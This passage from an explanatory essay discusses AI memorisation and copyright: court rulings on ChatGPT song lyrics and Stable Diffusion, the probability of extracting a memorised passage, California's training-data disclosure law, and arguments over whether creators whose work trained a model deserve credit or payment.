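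Memorisation became central in November 2025, when a Munich court decided a case against OpenAI brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court held that these outputs infringed copyright and that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics. It compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Courts make much the same inference from access and similarity in cases about human songwriters, and the Munich court did not need an influence score to make it. The judgment was open to appeal when issued.

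That same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, holding that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. According to Lemley and Cooper, American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised.

The question is difficult because a language model stores statistical relationships and usually picks its words partly at random. The probability that it reproduces a passage of 50 tokens is:

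p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here each p is the probability of the correct next token, given all the tokens before it. If every p is 0.99, the model reproduces the whole passage about 61% of the time. If every p is 0.9, it does so about once in 194 attempts. For an unfamiliar passage where every p is 0.3, the probability is about 7 in 10²⁷, which is effectively never.

One success in 194 attempts is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, but it is less clear that the model contains a copy if the other 193 attempts fail. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy only if the work is easy to extract. They think this is the most likely outcome under current law but find it unsatisfying as policy.

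Memorisation also has practical advantages as evidence. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to extract a song from it, without the access that attribution requires. Extracted lyrics show exactly which words the model reproduced. But a high influence score for a song might reflect its rhyme scheme or the fact that it is in German, and copyright protects neither.

### What developers must disclose in California

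A songwriter who fails to extract her song may not know whether the developer used it. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information.

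The law does not require a list of individual works. A developer could disclose that it used text from the public web, some of it under copyright, and the songwriter would still not know whether her lyrics were included. If the summary named a lyrics website that carries her songs, she would have some evidence that the developer had access to them. But even an outside expert could not calculate from the summary whether her songs affected any output.

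### Credit for a contribution

Artists who cannot prove infringement may still feel they deserve credit or payment because a model learned from their work. *Diffusing the Creator* (Khosrowi, Finn and Clark, 2023) supports some of these claims. It argues that a generated image is usually the work of a collective, which can include the user, the developers, the AI system and the people who made the training data. On this view, credit depends on the nature and significance of each contribution.

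One test is what the output would have looked like without the contribution. Khosrowi and colleagues also consider how much control the contributor had, how original the contribution was, how much time and effort it took, and how directly it affected the output. No single feature is necessary or sufficient.

In one example from Khosrowi and colleagues, a digital artist named Jamal has spent years developing a distinctive style, which an image generator can now imitate. The generator could not do this without his pictures, and if he had used warmer colours, the imitations would have them too. Jamal is therefore a co-creator of these images, though a distant one because he had no direct part in making them. Another man, Jimmy, has posted 27 ordinary pictures of his cat, which make no recognisable difference to any generated cat. Khosrowi and colleagues think that even a weak claim like Jamal's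 may entitle him to credit or to a say in whether his work is used, but they leave open whether anyone should pay him.

Jamal's case is unusually favourable because the user asks for his style. Dai and Gifford found that removing an artist's entire work can leave an image essentially unchanged, and such an artist would do badly on the first test. Khosrowi and colleagues can still credit the makers of training data as a group, since their work is highly relevant when taken together, but this does not determine how much credit any one member should receive.

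### Payment for use

If developers paid each person only for the difference their work made, they could end up paying no one. Suppose a company earns £1 million from an image generator trained on the work of 1,000 illustrators, and removing any one illustrator's work would not reduce its earnings. Each illustrator would receive nothing, although the company would have no product if it removed all of their work. Under this rule, a company could also reduce its payments by using more people's work without permission. Sharing a tenth of the revenue equally would give each illustrator £100, but no attribution method can establish that a tenth is the right amount.

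On a rival view, the important questions are whether the company used the work and whether it needed permission. A bakery could replace any one farmer's wheat, which lowers the price the farmer can ask, but it still has to pay for the wheat it takes. By the same reasoning, Jimmy could have a claim for the use of his cat pictures even though they made no difference to the generator.

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is closer to this second view. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion over pirated copies of books, roughly $3,000 per book, regardless of how much each book had influenced the company's models.

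However, defenders of this view have to explain why training requires permission at all. People who learn to draw by studying published pictures don't normally owe the artists anything, and the judge in *Bartz* held that copying books to train a model was fair use, which American copyright law permits without payment. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* reached the same result but emphasised that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the judge rejected fair use mainly because Ross was developing a competing product. None of these rulings depended on how much a particular work had influenced a particular output.

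Causal contribution alone doesn't seem to create a right to payment. A teacher may shape a novelist's style without a claim to the royalties. But once a company has agreed to pay, or the law requires it to, contribution could be a reasonable basis for dividing the money if it can be estimated accurately enough.

In some cases, developers can record the use of a work instead of estimating its influence. Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan, writing for Creative Commons in *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), point out that many AI systems now retrieve documents before they answer, which makes it much easier to cite sources. A citation can acknowledge an author, help a reader check a claim, and send readers or money to the original. A publisher and a developer could also agree on a fee for each article retrieved, without working out what the model would have written if the article had not existed.
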